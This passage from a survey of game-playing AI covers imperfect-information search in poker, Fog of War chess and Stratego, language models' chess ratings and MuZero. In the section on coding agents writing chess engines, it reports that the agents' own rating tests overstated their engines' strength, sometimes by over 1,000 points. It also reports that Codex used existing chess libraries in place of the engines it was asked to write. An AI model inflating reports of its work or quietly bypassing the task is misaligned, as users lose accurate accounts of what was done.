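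The second error is *non-locality*. Suppose an opponent holds either an ace or a king, with equal chances. They could win at once by ending the game with the ace, but would lose by ending it with the king, so with the king they play on. If the opponent continues, the player can infer that the opponent holds the king. The sampling program still deals the opponent the ace half the time, because its search starts from the current position and doesn't include the earlier branch in which the opponent ends the game.

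These errors can have a large effect. Frank and colleagues (1998) report in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* that sampling solved 66% of a set of bridge problems from a textbook, while a new algorithm solved over 95% and exposed five mistakes in the book.

Yet sampling made GIB the strongest bridge program in the world by 2001, roughly level with human experts. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) found that sampling does worst when a player's last few choices can still change the result, because the program then evaluates its options as if it could always put off the important decision. Sampling does better when hidden information comes out quickly. Every play in bridge or the German card game Skat reveals a card, whereas a poker bet reveals none.

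They also measured how much sampling loses in Skat, using deals that were still undecided with three tricks left. On these deals, sampling scored 0.42 fewer tournament points per deal than a near-equilibrium strategy. Only about 15% of deals are undecided that late, so the loss over a 180-deal tournament is about 11 points, while luck alone produces a standard deviation of 778. This measures only endgame mistakes, but it helps explain why sampling could do so well despite its known faults.

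### Why a poker position has no value of its own

In poker, the missing information matters much more. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets another 100, and your hand beats a bluff but nothing else. Calling loses 100 chips if the opponent has a strong hand and wins 200 if they are bluffing. If 20% of the opponent's bets here are bluffs, calling is worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40 chips. If half are bluffs, it is worth +50. Folding is worth 0 in both cases.

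The two cases have the same cards on the table, the same pot and the same bet, but they differ in how often the opponent would have bet with hands they do not hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on what players would have done in situations that did not arise, as well as on what they do next.

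A chess program can solve a position without knowing how the players reached it. In a game with hidden information, the best strategy in one part of the tree can depend on strategies in other parts, as Zhang and Sandholm (2021) note in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*. This is the main difference between the two classes of game. Alpha-beta search and MCTS both judge a position from what comes after it, so neither works in games with hidden information without changes.

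### Counterfactual regret minimisation

One remedy is to solve the whole game at once. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, does this by playing two strategies against each other repeatedly. After each round, it calculates every move's *regret*, which is how much more that move would have scored than the strategy did. In the next round, it plays the moves whose total regret over all rounds so far is positive, in proportion to those totals.

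The table shows five rounds of the double-scissors game, with both players starting from equal thirds and using the same rule.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Total regrets after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 40% | −1.13, 0.2, 1.87 |

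In the first round, rock would have scored 1/3 against an opponent playing equal thirds, so both players switch to rock. They then regret not playing paper, and later scissors. Their strategy keeps changing, but with enough rounds its average over all rounds gets as close as desired to the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. After five rounds, the average is 33% rock, 52% paper and 15% scissors.

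In a larger game, CFR keeps a separate set of regret totals for every information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that information set if the player were trying to reach it. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption about the player, without which the algorithm would learn nothing about situations that the player's current strategy avoids.

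The guaranteed limit on CFR's error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that limit takes four times as many rounds. CFR also needs memory for every information set. According to Long and colleagues, the largest poker games that programs could solve grew from 10⁷ states in 2003 to 10¹² in 2008, mostly because of CFR. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, which makes the game tree far too large to solve this way.

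### Safe subgame solving

Programmers first simplified no-limit hold'em by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. Solving the simplified game with CFR gives a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, the program can then solve the part of the game it has reached, called a *subgame*, in more detail.

To do so, it needs probabilities for the opponent's cards, and taking them from the blueprint can be dangerous. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the double-scissors game. Suppose the second player's program calculates that the first player chooses rock 40.02% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 19.99%. The program then plays paper every time, because paper is the best reply to that mix. An opponent who knows how the program works can play scissors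 and win 2 points every game, so a tiny error in the estimate has turned a safe strategy into a losing one.

*Safe* subgame solving prevents this by adding a rule to the calculation. The opponent can refuse to play the subgame and instead take what they could have won with their hand against the blueprint. The program then looks for a strategy that makes refusing at least as good as playing for every hand the opponent might hold. If it finds one, the opponent can't gain by changing their earlier play to reach the subgame, so the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

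One variant maximises the smallest improvement across all the opponent's possible hands. Another accounts for mistakes the opponent made on the way to the subgame. The program can safely give back up to what the opponent lost through those mistakes, which leaves it more strategies to choose from. The program can also repeat the process after every bet. If the opponent bets an unusual amount, the program adds that amount to the subgame and solves it again, whereas earlier programs rounded it to the nearest bet size in their model of the game.

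These methods usually had to solve the subgame to the end of the hand, which was too slow early in the hand. Brown, Sandholm and Amos found a way to stop sooner. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game and must make the same choice in all states they cannot tell apart. If a one-ply search of the double-scissors game lets the opponent choose between always rock, always paper and always scissors, it must account for the three scores derived earlier, and it finds the right mix. In poker, fewer than ten such strategies were enough for strong play. Their program Modicum, running on a 4-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, beat two earlier top programs.

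### Searching over beliefs

The third remedy changes what counts as a position. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a card game in which two players each get one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then update the odds on both players' cards.

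The two games are strategically identical if the players know each other's strategies, but the second has no private information. Its position is a *public belief state*, made up of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move is a set of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. In a two-player zero-sum game, a public belief state has a single value under perfect play, unlike an ordinary poker position.

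In the double-scissors game, the position after the hidden move is described by the three probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Its value to the first player is the lowest of the three scores derived earlier, because the second player will choose the best reply to those probabilities. The position is worth −1 if the first player always plays rock, −1/3 if they play each move a third of the time, and 0 if they play rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time. A one-ply search over beliefs therefore finds the equilibrium that a one-ply search over moves missed.

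*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a value network needs the beliefs about both players' private cards. If it receives only the public actions, it has no well-defined value to learn. If it also receives the private card, it evaluates a position that the opponent cannot respond to, because the opponent doesn't know the card.

Search is still harder than in chess, because a move can be any combination of 156 probabilities. ReBeL, the program by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, handles this by running CFR on a small subgame and using a value network at the leaves. The beliefs at a leaf depend on the strategies leading to it, so ReBeL must rerun the network in every CFR round. In a real game, the opponent doesn't announce probabilities, so ReBeL stops at a random round and assumes that both players have been using that round's strategies. The researchers prove that,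 with an accurate network and enough rounds, this comes close to equilibrium play on average and needs no extra safety rule.

### Results in poker

DeepStack, published by Schmid and colleagues in 2017, was the first program to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It combined search with a network that evaluated beliefs, but because the network learned from randomly generated situations, DeepStack needed poker-specific shortcuts. Brown, Sandholm and Amos point out that its opponents were not elite players and that it never beat the best earlier programs. Brown and Sandholm had built a rival program, Libratus, but the evidence for DeepStack's strength is limited in the ways they describe.

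In 2017, Libratus beat four of the best human specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 39. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Libratus looked up a precomputed strategy in the first half of each hand and used safe subgame solving in the second. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time.

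In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em. Its search let opponents choose among several strategies at the depth limit. With more than two players, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results rather than a theorem.

Dong Kim did best of the four humans who played Libratus, losing by 29 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 78. He later lost to ReBeL by 165 thousandths per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. The difference of 136 has a standard error of about 104, so these matches do not show that ReBeL is stronger than Libratus. ReBeL's advance was learning through self-play and search with much less knowledge of poker.

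ReBeL's method also works without hidden information. In chess, where players know the full position, it reduces to something close to AlphaZero with a different search algorithm. But Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues tested it only on poker and Liar's Dice. Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, applied one algorithm to both kinds of game. It grows its search tree as MCTS does while running CFR on the part built so far. It beat the best openly available program at no-limit hold'em and played chess and Go strongly, though not as well as AlphaZero.

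### Chess in the fog

Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, uses the usual board and pieces, but players see only their own pieces and the squares their pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the king, and nobody announces check. The game involves no chance, and both sides know the starting position, so all the uncertainty comes from the opponent's unseen moves.

Beliefs are much harder to handle in Fog of War chess than in poker. In two-player hold'em, a program can list all of the about 1.6 million ways to deal both players' cards. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculate that a single information set in Fog of War chess often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. To search over public beliefs, a program must also include positions that the player has ruled out but that the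 opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. There can be 10¹⁸ of these.

Their program, Obscuro, leaves most of them out. It chooses a move as follows.

1. List every position consistent with what the program has seen, usually at most a million, and pick a few hundred at random.
2. Combine them with the search tree from the previous move. Drop any position if the program knows that the opponent knows that the program has ruled it out.
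3. Run a fast version of CFR on this tree to approximate an equilibrium.
4. Add new positions to the tree where the current strategies lead, and score them with Stockfish 14's evaluation function.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then choose at random among at most three of the most probable moves.

Step 2 can discard something relevant, so the method has no safety guarantee. Stockfish also scores positions as if both players could see the whole board. But the search above the leaves respects information sets, so Obscuro can bluff, which it would not do if it assumed the opponent could see everything.

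Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program had lost to the world's highest-rated player, often by wasting a good position in the endgame. Obscuro scored 85% against that program over 1,000 games. It then won 97 of 100 games against people with a wide range of ratings and beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. If Obscuro and the top-ranked player had been equally strong, a result this one-sided would occur about 1.2% of the time. The top-ranked player had a night to study the first ten games. In all the games, each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Games this fast are normal for this variant but give a program an advantage.

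Ordinary chess skill still matters a lot. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one. But the weakened program still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the new search was a major improvement by itself. Limiting randomness also helped. The standard program scored 70% against a version that mixed its moves more freely, presumably because low-probability moves in an approximate equilibrium are often mistakes.

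Hidden information also means that a player can lose without making a mistake. Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against an opponent that moved at random, but Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to such an opponent. A random queen move can attack the king from out of sight, and defending against every such attack would weaken the player's game too much elsewhere. In ordinary chess, a player who can force at least a draw never has to risk losing.

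### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so a program cannot list every arrangement with its probability. DeepMind's DeepNash reached a high level in 2022 by learning without search, but the best humans remained stronger.

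Ataraxos, by Sokota and colleagues, overtook them in 2025. Self-play is unstable in such games because strategies can keep cycling, as in the double-scissors table. Ataraxos dampens this by starting training with large changes and a strong penalty on extreme strategies, then gradually reducing both. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

To choose a move, Ataraxos uses the second network to generate likely arrangements and plays out each candidate move with its own policy. It then adjusts its move probabilities once, by a small amount, as if the results had come from training. This resembles the old bridge method, but it avoids the main source of strategy fusion because Ataraxos does not solve each arrangement as if the pieces were visible.

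Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

Hidden information makes chess-style search unsound, but a program can sometimes play well without any search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes such a program for Generals.io, a fast strategy game with hidden territory and simultaneous moves. After seven days of ordinary self-play on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

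None of these matches measures exploitability. In a large game, nobody can compute the best possible reply to a program's strategy. KataGo's losses in Go show that a program can beat every normal opponent and still have a serious weakness. Researchers have tried a simple automated attacker on some poker programs. It lost heavily to ReBeL, but a better attacker might not lose.

### What each kind of game tests

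Chess and shogi test calculation and judgement. All the relevant facts are on the board, so the only obstacle is the size of the game tree, and against perfect play a player gains nothing from being unpredictable. Strength at these games is therefore poor evidence of skill with hidden information. Stockfish, for example, can find a mate many moves deep but cannot represent an opponent's false beliefs.

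In poker and Stratego, a player has to infer what the opponent's actions reveal, avoid revealing too much in return, and mix moves in the right proportions to stay unpredictable. A program still has to calculate, but over what each player might know. Obscuro's results with a weaker evaluation function suggest that Fog of War chess requires these skills as well as those of ordinary chess.

Both classes leave out many of the difficulties of real problems. The programs have the exact rules, can simulate millions of games, choose from a fixed set of legal moves and receive an undisputed score. The two-player games are also zero-sum, so players have no reason to cooperate or make promises. Some games with hidden information do involve cooperation or persuasion. Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, in which players cooperate by giving limited hints. Werewolf, a game of open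 discussion and lying on which researchers test language models, depends almost entirely on persuasion. But even these games have fixed rules and an agreed way to win.

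## How general language models play chess and other games

Werewolf is one of many games that researchers now use to test general language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Nobody designs these models for a particular game, but they can play chess if a program sends them the position as text and they reply with a move. In late 2026 the best play about as well as a strong club player, which is far below Stockfish and also below transformers trained only on chess.

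### Strength in late 2026

The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings from game results, using several engines with fixed ratings as anchors. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026) tested three of the leaderboard's models over 32 games each while developing Queen, a language model that plays chess. The table gives the leaderboard's figures from mid-November 2026. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

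| Model | Leaderboard rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first attempt | Rating in the Queen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% | 2201 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 100% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% | – |
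| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high) | 735 | 490–980 | 14 | 98.4% | 1822 |

Google's Gemini models lead the leaderboard, but it has too few games to rank them against each other. The leaderboard's estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon corresponds to an over-the-board chess rating of about 2130.

Models were much weaker in 2025. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that most could not consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The strongest model it rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached about 758 on Chess.com's scale. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models over more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs. Twenty of the leaderboard's language-model entries now rank above Maia-1100.

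One of the twenty, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, was released in September 2023 and has a rating of 1643. It ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol even though it answers without working through the position first. Kolasani and colleagues note that earlier reports of surprisingly good chess often came from asking a model to continue a written game record, which is closer to its training than a conversation about a position.

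Puzzles test whether a model can find a good move in a single position. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (December 2025) has 100 positions from computer-generated games, each with one best move according to Stockfish. The positions were new, so models could not have memorised them. When the test was published, the best model solved less than 40%. Five human players each tried 20 puzzles. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%. Because each player tried so few puzzles, their scores have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

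*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) tested cheaper models on 559 Lichess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55%, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort 32% and GPT-4o Mini 6%. These scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, because a model had to find every move of a solution up to five moves long.

### Why the ratings disagree

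The leaderboard and the Queen study give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating, but their ratings differ by 484 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 1,087 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding a constant to one set would therefore not convert it into the other.

Chance explains part of this. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. A rating from 32 games has a standard error of roughly 80–90 points, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 130-point lead over Sol could be luck. More games would reduce the error, but a single game with Sol at high effort often cost more than $15. The disagreement about Luna is too large to be chance.

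The rating scales also come from different pools of players. For their paper and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, Kolasani and colleagues used an engine with known Chess.com ratings. Both sets of ratings in the table refer to Lichess, but one uses its slow games, while Bhaskar and colleagues compare theirs with human blitz ratings.

A player's measured rating also depends on the choice of opponents, especially if the player has unusual weaknesses. Suppose a model plays at a level of 2200 but forfeits one game in ten through illegal moves. Against opponents rated 1400, it should score 99%, but the forfeits reduce this to 89%, which implies a rating of about 1765. Against opponents rated 2200, the forfeits reduce its score from 50% to 45%, which implies a rating of about 2165, 400 points higher.

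Tests also differ in how they handle illegal moves. Kolasani and colleagues let a model request a list of legal moves and gave it up to three attempts at a valid reply. Chessdom reported that the first chess contest in Game Arena, a testing platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, gave models no tools and no checking of their moves. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is illegal 1.8% of the time. At that rate, about half of a model's 40-move games will include at least one illegal attempt. A test that ends the game at the first illegal move will produce a much lower rating than one that lets the model try again.

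### What goes wrong

A bad result can mean that the model misread the board, failed to give a legal move in the right format, or chose a legal move without foreseeing the opponent's reply. Overall ratings combine these errors, but some experiments separate them.

A chess engine updates an exact copy of the board after every move it considers. A language model has to work out the new position from text, and an early mistake can make the rest of its analysis wrong. Kolasani and colleagues showed that even the format of the current position can matter. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% against a random opponent when given a diagram made of chess symbols, and 95% when given the same board in *FEN*, a standard one-line notation. The chess was equally hard in both formats, so the difference probably came from how well the model read the board. The format made almost no difference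 for Grok 3 Mini.

Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37%, evidently because the model relied on the list to avoid illegal moves. Without the list, o4-mini's score rose from 73% to 87%, although with 30 games per setting this rise could be due to chance.

A model can give an illegal reply for reasons other than losing track of the board. Lesort and colleagues listed the legal moves in every question, yet 9% of the replies from one model, Muse Spark, counted as illegal, and they suggest that bad formatting caused some of them. Muse Spark solved 32% of the puzzles. GPT-4o Mini solved only 6%, though just 1.1% of its replies were illegal, so following the rules and finding good moves are largely separate skills.

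In 2025, language models' main problem at chess was often failing to give a valid reply. Against an opponent that chose its moves at random, models not trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 72% of their games because they broke the instructions, and only 3% by checkmate. Reasoning models broke the instructions in 24% of games and were never checkmated.

Current models rarely make illegal moves, so most of their losses must come from poor legal ones. More reasoning reduces poor moves. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort.

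Bhaskar and colleagues measured calculation more directly by asking models to write out the best line for both sides in 1,000 tactical puzzles. They checked every move with Stockfish and counted a loss of at least 10 percentage points as a mistake.

| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% |
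| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% |

About a fifth of the lines that Gemini and Sol began correctly went wrong later. Sol's written analyses averaged only 23.8 plies, including side lines. Stockfish can check many replies that a language model never mentions.

### Queen, a language model that reads a chess network

Queen combines a general language model with a network that already plays chess very well. Bhaskar and colleagues built and trained it as follows.

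1. *Connect the two networks.* They started with BT5, a Leela network with 240 million weights, and SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion. They added layers with about 470 million weights that let the language model use BT5's activations for each square. The whole system has nearly 4 billion weights.
2. *Teach the language model to read the chess network.* They trained the new layers on questions that a program could answer, such as which piece stands on a square or which checks are possible. Later questions asked about the position after one to eight further moves. SmolLM3 and BT5 stayed unchanged at this stage.
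3. *Teach it to write explanations.* GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. After training on these, the model had a rating of 1782.
4. *Analyse the next positions.* For each of roughly 400,000 positions, the model suggests three moves and analyses the position after each one.
5. *Combine the analyses.* Another language model, Qwen3.8, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. It must recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation.
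6. *Train on the result.* The researchers keep the new explanation only if Stockfish prefers its line to the model's original one. They train the model on these explanations and return to step 4.

Step 5 is one-ply backward induction, with written analyses alongside the scores. Like AlphaZero's network, the model learns from the results of its own search. But Queen's training also depended on Stockfish, which filtered the examples, corrected their numerical evaluations and supplied a good move when the model's three suggestions were all bad.

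Over seven rounds, the rating rose from 1782 to 2697. It fell once, from 2539 to 2434, a drop small enough to be chance. The final rating is close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730 and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating in the same test.

Much of this strength comes from BT5, which on its own has a higher rating than Queen. When the researchers replaced BT5 with a written list of the pieces and stopped after step 3, the model's rating was 514 instead of 1782. They give a rating of 514 to any player that loses all 32 games, so the model was very weak, but its exact strength is unknown. Skipping the questions in step 2 had the same effect even with BT5 connected, so the language model also had to learn to use the network's activations.

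Queen chose the same move as BT5 in 46% of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, so it does not simply repeat BT5's choices. Queen's advantage over general models is mostly in the first move. In the tactical puzzles, it later went wrong in about a quarter of the lines it began correctly, slightly more often than Gemini and Sol did.

Queen's explanations are also less reliable than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade how accurately each model used chess ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Queen scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol itself 3.61. Sol's grades may be biased towards its own style, but Queen's errors are easy to find. In one published example, Queen recommends a sensible queen move but says that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

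The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol in step 3 were not essential. A second version began with explanations that a program assembled from Stockfish's old handmade evaluation features. It started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the main version after the same number of rounds.

### Search outside and inside the model

Queen searches during training, but a language model can also search while it plays. In the 2024 paper *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, John Schultz and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with a model trained on board games.

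In *external* search, an ordinary program runs MCTS. The language model suggests moves, predicts the position after each one and estimates its value, while the program stores the tree and selects which line to explore next. In *internal* search, the model has learned from examples to write out a search tree as text, including moves, positions and values, and then choose a move.

Both methods made the model stronger, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while searching far fewer positions per move than a conventional engine. In external search, the program cannot lose its place in the tree or miscalculate an average. Internal search needs no separate program, but the model has to do all the bookkeeping in text, and an error can affect everything it writes afterwards. General reasoning models also consider moves and replies in text, but without being given a fixed search procedure.

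### Writing an engine instead

A language model can avoid having to track the board by writing a program that does it. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (June 2026), Acher and Jézéquel asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines, without giving them any advice about chess or program design. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, many of which used alpha-beta search, quiescence search and transposition tables.

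Acher and Jézéquel measured the engines' strength by playing them against five engines with known ratings and, in some cases, against each other. The table shows the strongest engine written from scratch in each of nine languages, next to the agent's own estimate of its strength.

| Language | Measured rating | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2096 ± 132 | 2212 |
| Rust | 1989 ± 105 | 1879 |
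| C++ | 1709 ± 111 | 2087 |
| Python | 1616 ± 55 | 1800 |
| C | 1440 ± 193 | 1997 |
| x86-64 assembly | 1403 ± 196 | 2481 |
| COBOL | 1365 ± 80 | 1600–1700 |
| Brainfuck | 1299 ± 94 | 1582 |
| SQL | 523 ± 297 | 900–1020 |

GPT-5.4, one of the models that Codex used, is rated only 1148 on the Lichess leaderboard when it chooses the moves itself. Codex's translation of the Java engine into Rust reached 1922. The two ratings are on different scales, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these models can write programs that play much better than they do. A correct program tracks the board exactly and can search thousands of positions per second.

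Speed matters, since a COBOL translation of the same Java engine reached only 1404, but it is not enough. The fastest C engine searched about a hundred times as many positions per second as a typical Python engine, yet the best Python engine was stronger than both C engines.

For 15 of the engines, the agent had written its own rating test, and 11 of these tests overestimated the engine's strength by 200 points or more. The largest error was 1,078 points, for the assembly engine. The agent's estimate implied that this engine would score about 90% against the Java engine, but the measured ratings imply about 2%.

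Acher and Jézéquel found several causes for the inflated results. The agents typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, often with a fraction of a second per move. They also relied on Stockfish's limited-strength setting, which played at only about 2050 when set to 2400. Repeating the agents' tests gave similarly inflated results, so chance was not the main problem. An agent that uses such a test to decide whether a change helped may keep a harmful change or stop too early. Two of the four most accurate estimates came from agents that had played at least 100 games at each of several levels.

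Codex also avoided part of the task in two engines by using existing libraries for the rules of chess. It used a Python library when asked for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, and a similar library for its first Rust engine. In another session, an agent turned down the user's suggestion to move the chess logic from Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, to Python.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

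Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with chess, and OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament. The permanent rankings come from games between every pair of models. Google promised more than a hundred games per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying that the first chess ranking used more than 40.

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents chess as a test of strategic reasoning, poker as a test of managing risk, and Werewolf as a test of communication and detecting deception. In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation.

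Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. This could mean that the games share important skills, or that these models were simply better than their rivals at most things. Two closely related models leading two rankings are too little evidence to tell which. Game Arena was due to publish its poker ranking two days after Kelly's announcement, so the announcement has no poker results to compare with these.

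A separate poker test gave a different order. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 finished first, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Yet GPT-5.2 has the lowest chess rating of the three on the Lichess leaderboard, with 1072 at high effort, compared with 1866 for Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort and 1445 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

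This is some evidence that the games test different abilities, which is consistent with poker's hidden information requiring additional skills. The evidence is not strong because the two tests may have used different effort settings, and Gemini 3 Flash's chess rating ranges from 328 at minimal effort to 1866 at medium. A model can also finish high at a ten-player table by winning a lot against the weakest models, so the ranking does not measure how hard a model would be to exploit.

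A better comparison would test the same models under the same conditions in every game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that does this for ten games, including perfect-information board games, games with hidden information and social games. It converts every result into a comparison between two models and gives each game equal influence, so that quick games do not dominate the overall ranking. It also scores each game on the skills it requires, which makes gaps in the selection of games easier to see. The system schedules fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, which cut the number of matches needed by about 62%.

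## Planning when the rules are not given

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect when the game is over. Many tasks have no such simulator. DeepMind's MuZero searches without one by learning to predict what its moves lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues first described it in a 2019 preprint, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and published it in *Nature* in 2020.

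### One simulation, step by step

MuZero has three connected networks.

- The *representation network* turns recent observations, such as board positions or video-game screens, into a grid of numbers called a *hidden state*.
- The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The *prediction network* takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

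Suppose MuZero is playing White in chess and starts a new simulation.

1. *Encoding.* Before the first simulation, the representation network has already turned the last 100 positions into the hidden state at the root. This happens once per search.
2. *Selection.* The program chooses a move with nearly the same rule as AlphaZero. It picks a pawn move that earlier simulations have tried, so it looks up the hidden state stored for that move. From there it picks a knight move for Black that it has not tried before.
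3. *Expansion.* The dynamics network combines the stored hidden state with the knight move and outputs a new hidden state. The prediction network gives this state a policy and a value.
4. *Backup.* The program adds the value to the averages for both moves, changing its sign at each ply.

The program never sets up the board that these two moves would produce. A simulation runs the dynamics and prediction networks at most once each, so it takes about as much computation as a simulation in AlphaZero.

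In Atari video games, players earn points along the way, so the backup also includes predicted rewards. It multiplies points by 0.997 for each step into the future. If a line of three actions earns 0, 10 and 0 points and ends in a state worth 50, its total is 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50 ≈ 59.5.

To train the networks, the program encodes a position from a stored game and gives the dynamics network the next five moves of that game. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the search's move probabilities, the value with the later result, and the reward with the actual one. The hidden state only has to support these three predictions, so it doesn't have to match the real position or even contain enough information to redraw the board.

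### What MuZero still needs

MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions it simulates during search. Deeper in the tree, its search could include illegal moves, but it soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. It can also search past checkmate, and its networks learn to keep predicting the same result after the game has ended.

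MuZero can plan without the rules, but it still needs an ordinary game program to apply them during self-play. That program updates the board and reports the result. Programmers also specify the board's layout and the full list of possible moves. For board games, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to generate self-play.

### Results in board games and Atari

With 800 simulations per move for both programs, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go.

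The table compares MuZero with earlier agents on 57 Atari games. A score of 0% means playing as well as random play, and 100% means playing as well as a human tester. R2D2 and LASER learned without a model of the game. The MuZero Reanalyze version learns more from each game by searching old positions again with its latest networks.

| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
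| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

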